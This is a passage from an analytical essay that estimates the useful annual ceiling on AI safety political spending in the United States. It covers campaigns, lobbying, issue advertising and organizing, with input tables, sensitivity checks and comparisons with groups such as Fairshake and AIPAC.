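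Little of the effect lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid and typically stayed 14 minutes in the original conversations, advantages that a campaign can't count on.

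Campaigns are therefore limited by voters' attention, which AI doesn't increase. Both sides can also use the same systems, so some of the effect will cancel out. And if software can hold a conversation for a few cents, campaigns will need less money to talk to the same number of people. AI may raise the return on a campaign's first million dollars while lowering the total it can usefully spend.

AI could help more inside the organizations. An analyst with good AI tools can follow more bills and draft more amendments, and a grantmaker can read applications faster, so each group may need fewer junior staff than the earlier estimates assume. Senior people are harder to replace. The participants in these experiments were talking to strangers and weren't told whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, whereas a committee aide who relies on a lobbyist's word wants somebody who was right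 last time and will suffer for being wrong. The experiments also didn't test political judgment. AI could have quickly written persuasive advertisements for or against Trahan's draft, but the safety groups' hardest decision was whether to oppose it.

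## An estimate of the useful annual ceiling

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much AI safety politics could usefully spend in a year. Kim came closest in The Counterfactual, where she wrote that donors could "rapidly deploy several billions of dollars" into media, movement-building and political infrastructure, but she didn't say over how many years or estimate what the last billion would achieve. Leicht expected extra money to do little once a group is well funded, but he didn't say how much money that takes.

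Other published figures cover how much people could raise or planned to spend. Astral Codex Ten calculated that a thousand people giving $7,000 each would produce $7 million of hard money, and suggested that this was about as much as anyone could raise for any cause. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). It spent about $35 million on candidates, or 28 percent of the planned amount.

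The network spent some of the rest on other things, and it also had less to spend than it expected. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pulled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside the company. Even so, a rich network with experienced staff spent far less on candidates than it had budgeted.

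The estimate below is a new calculation that adds up how much money each channel could use in a year. Each input has a low, a central and a high value. Several inputs are guesses, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the sum.

### Turning a funding bar into dollars per race

In May 2026, the team that advises AI safety donors had funding bars of about $700 million for political gifts and about $3 billion for gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, both per 1 percent improvement in the long-run future.

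To apply these bars to an election, a donor has to convert them into a price for one percentage point of a candidate's chance of winning. The supporter who modeled the Bores race judged that electing him would cut existential risk by 1 in 5,000. If cutting that risk by one percentage point improves the future by about 1 percent, that improvement takes 50 such victories. At the $3 billion bar, each victory is worth $60 million, so each percentage point of the chance of winning is worth $600,000. At the $700 million bar, it is worth $140,000.

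The last two columns of this table show how much a candidate's whole side could spend in one primary before the next dollar fell below the bar. They are calculated from the illustrative curve from earlier, with early money counted double. On that curve, the first vote costs $300, and the price per vote has doubled by the time spending reaches $1 million.

| Most a donor will pay for a 1% better future | Gain needed from each further $1 million | Limit per primary, late money | Limit per primary, early money |
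|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million | 7.1 points | $0 | $0.5 million |
| $2 billion | 2.5 points | $1.1 million | $3.3 million |
| $3 billion | 1.7 points | $2.2 million | $5.4 million |
| $5 billion | 1 point | $4.3 million | $9.7 million |

Moving from the strictest bar to the loosest raises the limit for early money about 20-fold. With the square-root curve that Cox assumed, the increase would be 51-fold. Two donors who agree about every fact in a race can therefore reach very different ceilings if they use different bars.

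At the $700 million bar, politics was not yet saturated in May 2026, because willing donors were scarcer than good opportunities. A team that turns away political gifts costing $1 billion per 1 percent must expect to find enough better ones to use all the political money its donors will give. Billions of new dollars would use up the best opportunities, and the team would then have to accept gifts that cost more per 1 percent.

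It probably wouldn't fall all the way to $3 billion. A donor with new and unrestricted wealth can choose between a charity and a super PAC, but because of the tax deduction, giving $1 million to a charity costs some donors only about $659,000. For them, a political dollar has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a charitable one, which lowers the $3 billion bar to about $2 billion, the figure used in this estimate.

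The personal judgments behind these bars don't agree well. Neyman, who urged AI safety donors to support Bores, thought in late 2025 that gifts to the campaign did about 25 times as much good as gifts to standard AI safety charities, but the team's two bars differ by a factor of only 4.3. An ordinary charity may do less good than the bar requires, which could explain some of the gap. *My cost-effectiveness unit*, an essay on how to compare donations, uses a third figure, $5 billion per 1 percent, as its unit.

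Stein-Perlman valued a year of work by all AI safety nonprofits at about 50 billion times the value of one more donated dollar. Donors spend roughly $800 million a year on AI safety, so this estimate implies that the average dollar does about 60 times as much good as the next one. If that is roughly right, the money already in the field has paid for most of the best work, and the bar for new money should be low. But donors can't test the ratio, and they would have no evidence against a ratio of 6 either.

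The value of electing one good candidate is just as uncertain. If Bores's election would have cut existential risk by 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 5,000, only about the first $70,000 of early money in the primary would have been worth spending, and only by the loosest of the four bars.

### Inputs for elections

The estimate for congressional campaigns depends on the number of useful races and the useful sum for each. A typical cycle has 30 to 45 open primaries in safe seats, and 2026 also had 26 close general elections. If one candidate is clearly better on AI in about a quarter of these, a donor has roughly 15 useful races. The low estimate is 5, which covers little more than the few candidates with a real record on AI. The high estimate is 30. Leading the Future supported more than 40 candidates, by Curi's count, but many were in safe seats and didn't need the help.

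At the $2 billion bar, the useful sum per race is $1.1 million for late money and $3.3 million for early money. The central estimate is $2 million and the low estimate is $1 million. The high estimate is almost $6 million, which is the limit for late money if the price of a vote rises more slowly, doubling at $5 million instead of $1 million.

These values are generous because they assume all 15 candidates are as valuable as Bores and ignore money the candidates raise from donors who don't care about AI, which reduces how much more they can usefully absorb. Super PACs may also be much less effective than campaigns. If Cox's central estimate for Democratic primaries is right, even the first dollar of super PAC money there falls short of the $2 billion bar.

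Hard money and super PAC money reach the same voters, so adding a separate limit for each would double-count what a race can usefully absorb. The estimate sets one limit per race and assumes that hard money fills it first. More donors then increase the share of hard money, which campaigns can use better, but they don't raise the total.

The supply of hard money depends on how many people will give and how much each will give. By the end of March 2026, about 70 Anthropic employees had given to candidates. Transformer counted 162 donations by OpenAI employees. If OpenAI donors made as many donations each, on average, as Anthropic donors did, there were about 38 of them. On that assumption, the two companies had fewer than 110 donors, who together gave about $1.2 million.

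The advisers' figure of $50,000 per donor per year is a poor guide to what people give. Anthropic's three largest donors gave over $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, so almost no one else can have given $50,000. The central estimate is 500 donors giving $15,000 each, or $7.5 million, close to the total from Astral Codex Ten's thousand donors.

New wealth should increase the number of donors at Anthropic and elsewhere. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him while their president was funding the attacks. But some people will hold back to protect their careers. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* warns that a gift to one party's candidate can make it hard to get certain government jobs under the other party, even if the donor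 cared only about AI safety.

State campaigns are cheaper and more numerous. The central estimate is 20 races at $250,000 each. Both sides had already begun spending on state races by August 2026 (Chenoweth 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), so the cheapest opportunities may not last.

### Inputs for everything else

Covering every important office in Congress and the executive branch takes about 60 people, and another 30 could cover the main state capitals. At $300,000 each, these 90 people cost $27 million a year, and ten outside lobbying firms bring the total to about $29 million. The low estimate is 40 people, and the high estimate is 250, which suits a donor who believes that safety groups must come closer to matching the companies' lobbying.

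The estimate for issue advertising assumes one important vote in Congress each year. Four weeks of heavy advertising cost perhaps $24 million in a state as large as Texas. The average state has a little over a fifth of Texas's population, so the same advertising there would cost about $5 million, and reaching the voters of six undecided senators would cost $30 million. Message trials and a couple of films add $10 million, for a total of $40 million. If the trials show that advertising doesn't change what voters or legislators do, $5 million is plenty. The high value, $200 million, covers ten films and a $50 million campaign before each of three votes.

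Organizing is limited by how quickly volunteers form local groups, so the central estimate includes only 50 paid organizers at $100,000 each. The estimate leaves out policy research by charities, which doesn't depend on any of these political channels.

The estimate counts money where a group finally spends it. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC in one quarter, so adding the two groups' budgets would count that money twice. Anthropic's gifts belong under lobbying and issue advertising, because the company barred their use in federal elections. Outsiders often can't trace such transfers. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argued that AI safety groups should disclose more, as they ask AI companies to do.

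The table gives the results for a midterm year with today's organizations.

| Channel | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional campaigns | 5 races at $1 million: $5 million | 15 races at $2 million: $30 million | 30 races at $6 million: $180 million |
| Hard money included in the row above | 150 donors at $10,000: $1.5 million | 500 donors at $15,000: $7.5 million | 1,500 donors at $40,000: $60 million |
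| State campaigns | 10 races at $100,000: $1 million | 20 races at $250,000: $5 million | 60 races at $500,000: $30 million |
| Lobbying and policy staff | 40 people: $12 million | 90 people and ten firms: $29 million | 250 people: $75 million |
| Issue advertising and films | $5 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| Organizing | 20 organizers: $2 million | 50 organizers: $5 million | 300 organizers: $30 million |
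| Total | $25 million | $109 million | $515 million |

Actual spending in 2026 was above the central value for elections and probably below it for lobbying. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October, according to Curi, compared with the table's combined $35 million for congressional and state campaigns. Most of the difference came from one race. If Public First had spent $2 million on Bores instead of $13.2 million, the total would have been about $37 million.

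### Which inputs matter most

Here each input in turn takes its low or high value while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Total if low | Total if high |
|---|---|---|
| Issue advertising and films | $74 million | $269 million |
| Useful sum per congressional race | $94 million | $169 million |
| Lobbying and policy staff | $92 million | $155 million |
| Number of useful congressional races | $89 million | $139 million |
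| Organizers | $106 million | $134 million |
| State campaigns | $105 million | $134 million |

Issue advertising is the input that affects the estimate most, and it has the weakest evidence. The few good experiments on television advertising about issues found effects that faded within days, and nobody has published one about AI. A $1 million trial could therefore lead a donor who had planned on the central value to lower their estimate of the ceiling by $35 million or raise it by as much as $160 million.

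The useful sum per race comes second. Its range reflects how fast the price of a vote rises. Donors would need many races to learn this by comparing one race with another, but they can learn it more cheaply from small, randomized tests within a race, such as sending extra mail to some precincts and not others.

The six inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If they vary independently, squaring each difference from the central total, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a rough range of $60 million to $290 million. The funding bar isn't independent, because a looser bar raises the limits on nearly every channel. At $5 billion per 1 percent, the limit for late money in a primary is almost four times as high as at $2 billion.

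### How the ceiling changes from year to year

In an odd year, almost all the federal campaigns to support are for special elections or the next cycle. A presidential year adds the presidential primaries, and both parties will have open contests in 2028 because President Trump can't run again. A president can sign or veto a safety law and direct the agencies that enforce it.

Large sums don't reliably win presidential primaries. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic race and won only American Samoa. AI safety money would be better spent helping several candidates find a position on AI that suits their voters. The central estimate for this is $40 million, or $10 million for each of four candidates. The evidence on House primaries doesn't directly support that number, and the right one could be anywhere between $5 million and $200 million. The estimate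 excludes the presidential general election, where the parties already spend far more than AI donors could add.

The second half of the table assumes three years of building organizations. The policy staff doubles over that time, which requires growth of 26 percent a year, about the slower pace at which Coefficient Giving's team has grown. More state legislators with a record on AI run for Congress, so the number of useful races rises to 25. Trials identify advertisements that work, which justifies campaigns before two votes a year instead of one. All figures in the table are central values in millions of dollars.

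| Channel | Odd year, now | Midterm year, now | Presidential year, now | Odd year, later | Midterm year, later | Presidential year, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional campaigns | 5 | 30 | 30 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| Presidential primaries | 5 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| State campaigns | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Lobbying and policy staff | 29 | 29 | 29 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Issue advertising and films | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
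| Organizing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 109 | 149 | 174 | 218 | 278 |

Assuming steady growth between the two halves of the table, the central ceiling is about $100 million for 2027 and $200 million for 2028. Three years of building roughly doubles the ceiling but still leaves it well below a billion dollars. More than a third of the increase in a midterm year is extra issue advertising and films, which depends on the advertising trials succeeding. If they fail, the later midterm total is $178 million.

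A donor could still justify spending $1 billion in a single presidential year, but only by using the high value for almost every input and assuming that the organizations have already grown.

### What comparable groups spend

Spending by groups that have worked in American politics for decades provides a rough check on the estimate. An estimate far above what any of them spends would need a good explanation, although a rich group's spending doesn't prove that its last dollar was useful.

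The 2024 fundraising totals in the table come from Astral Codex Ten. White found that about half of Fairshake's spending on the 2026 elections backed candidates who lost. Everytown for Gun Safety is the largest gun-control group, and the League of Conservation Voters is an environmental group that works on climate.

| Spender | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Raised for the 2024 elections | $260 million |
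| Fairshake | Spent on the 2026 elections | $154.5 million |
| League of Conservation Voters | Planned for the 2024 elections | $120 million |
| AIPAC | Raised for the 2024 elections | $87 million |
| AI safety groups and donors | Spent on the 2026 elections by mid-October | $48 million |
| Everytown for Gun Safety | Planned for the 2024 elections | $45 million |
| Central estimate for AI safety | Elections in one midterm cycle, today's organizations | $41 million |
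| Real estate group | Raised for the 2024 elections | $20 million |

The central estimate for elections is close to what Everytown plans to spend and about half of AIPAC's total. Both groups are much older than the AI safety movement, and AIPAC has a large base of committed donors who can each give the maximum to many candidates. If AI safety acquired a similar base, its ceiling could reasonably approach AIPAC's total. Fairshake is the main reason to think a young movement could use far more, but its 2026 results weaken that case.

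The central estimate for AI safety staff, $29 million, is lower than the largest lobbying budgets. The National Association of Realtors reported about $86 million of federal lobbying in 2024. PhRMA, the drug companies' main trade group, reported about $30 million, which is close to the estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together are also close, at a current pace of about $25 million a year. By POGO's count, they have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

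A single rich person can spend more than any of these groups. Elon Musk gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October 2026 (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*). That is nearly twice the central ceiling for AI safety in a presidential year with today's organizations. But much of it went to a super PAC advertising for Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, where outside groups got the fewest views for their money.

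### Why there is so little money in politics

Campaigns and groups raised more than $16 billion for the 2026 elections, according to The Intercept. The central estimate for a midterm year is less than 1 percent of that, so it can look far too small.

Most of that money comes from people who want one party or candidate to win. It is spread across thousands of separate contests and pays for advertisements about whatever issue the voters in each contest already care about. Early in the 2026 cycle, about a tenth of political advertising mentioned healthcare. Candidates chose the subject because it won votes, so that share doesn't show how much healthcare advocates could usefully spend. If AI becomes as important to voters as healthcare, candidates will spend hundreds of millions talking about it without help from AI donors.

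The national total is also surprisingly small compared with what governments control. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, while the federal government spent nearly $2 trillion a year. If donations bought policy cheaply, companies should have given more until the price rose.

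Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes the wrong way. They concluded that people mostly give to politics because they like taking part, much as they might support a team or a church, and not as an investment. This is why giving rises with incomes rather than with the value of what the government controls.

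If they are right, AI donors should expect a low ceiling. Oil companies, banks and drug makers have had far more at stake for far longer and would have found the large opportunities by now, so their limited spending is evidence that an additional dollar usually buys little.

The opposite reading is that other industries have mistakenly spent too little. Companies in the same industry all benefit from a favorable law, so each has a reason to leave the political spending to the others. On that view, nobody knew what a few hundred million dollars could do until Fairshake tried it. Astral Codex Ten thought the attempt had basically worked. Campaign Legal Center found that the AI industry then copied Fairshake, but the industry has achieved little in Congress so far.

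The 2003 study also predates super PACs, and it dealt mostly with donations that the law capped at a few thousand dollars, which were unlikely to change many votes. It can't rule out that much larger sums work differently. Two industries have now spent such sums, but only one has gotten laws it wanted. That record supports a ceiling above what most interest groups spend, but not one ten times higher.

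### Saving for 2028

One percent of the Anthropic founders' pledge is about $1.5 billion. The central ceilings for 2027 and 2028 add up to about $300 million, so donors who set aside even that one percent for politics would have to save most of it or give it to something else. They lose little by saving if the alternative is spending above the ceiling.

Suppose a donor has $200 million for two similar years, and the good done in each year follows the logarithmic curve, with the return on the next dollar halved after the first $20 million. Spending $100 million in each year does 49 percent more good than spending everything in one year, entirely because less of the money is spent where returns are lowest.

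It is harder to choose between a useful dollar now and a more useful one in 2028. A donor should save if

chance the money will still matter × growth of savings × return in 2028 > return now

If the next dollar would do 1.5 times as much good in 2028 and savings grow by 5 percent, saving is better unless there is more than about a 37 percent chance that the money will come too late. People who expect very powerful AI soon have reason to take that possibility seriously. A president elected in November 2028 takes office in January 2029, and Congress may have set the main federal rules by then.

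Saving also doesn't have to mean holding Anthropic shares, whose price fell by more than a quarter in the first week of trading. *SHUT UP AND MULTIPLY*, a sequence of essays on AI safety philanthropy, includes an essay whose title recommends selling most of the Anthropic equity meant for such giving as soon as possible and reinvesting the money. The sequence also describes a possible rival use for the savings, which is to buy large amounts of computing power during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. If that proved a good way to spend billions, it would raise the funding bar and lower the ceiling for politics.

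Hard money is harder to save for later than some other kinds of political money. The cap on it applies to each election separately, so a donor who gives a candidate nothing for one election can't give double for the next. Donations early in a campaign are also worth more. Neyman thought that donations to Bores after December 31, 2025 would do only a little more than half as much good as donations shortly before that date. Most serious candidates for 2028 will announce in 2027, and hard money for them should follow quickly.

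Funding for policy staff can't wait either, because the later ceilings depend on hiring and training people now. It makes more sense to save the money for super PACs and advertising, because vendors will still be available in 2028, and by then donors will know which candidates are running, which votes are close and whether any of the advertisements work.
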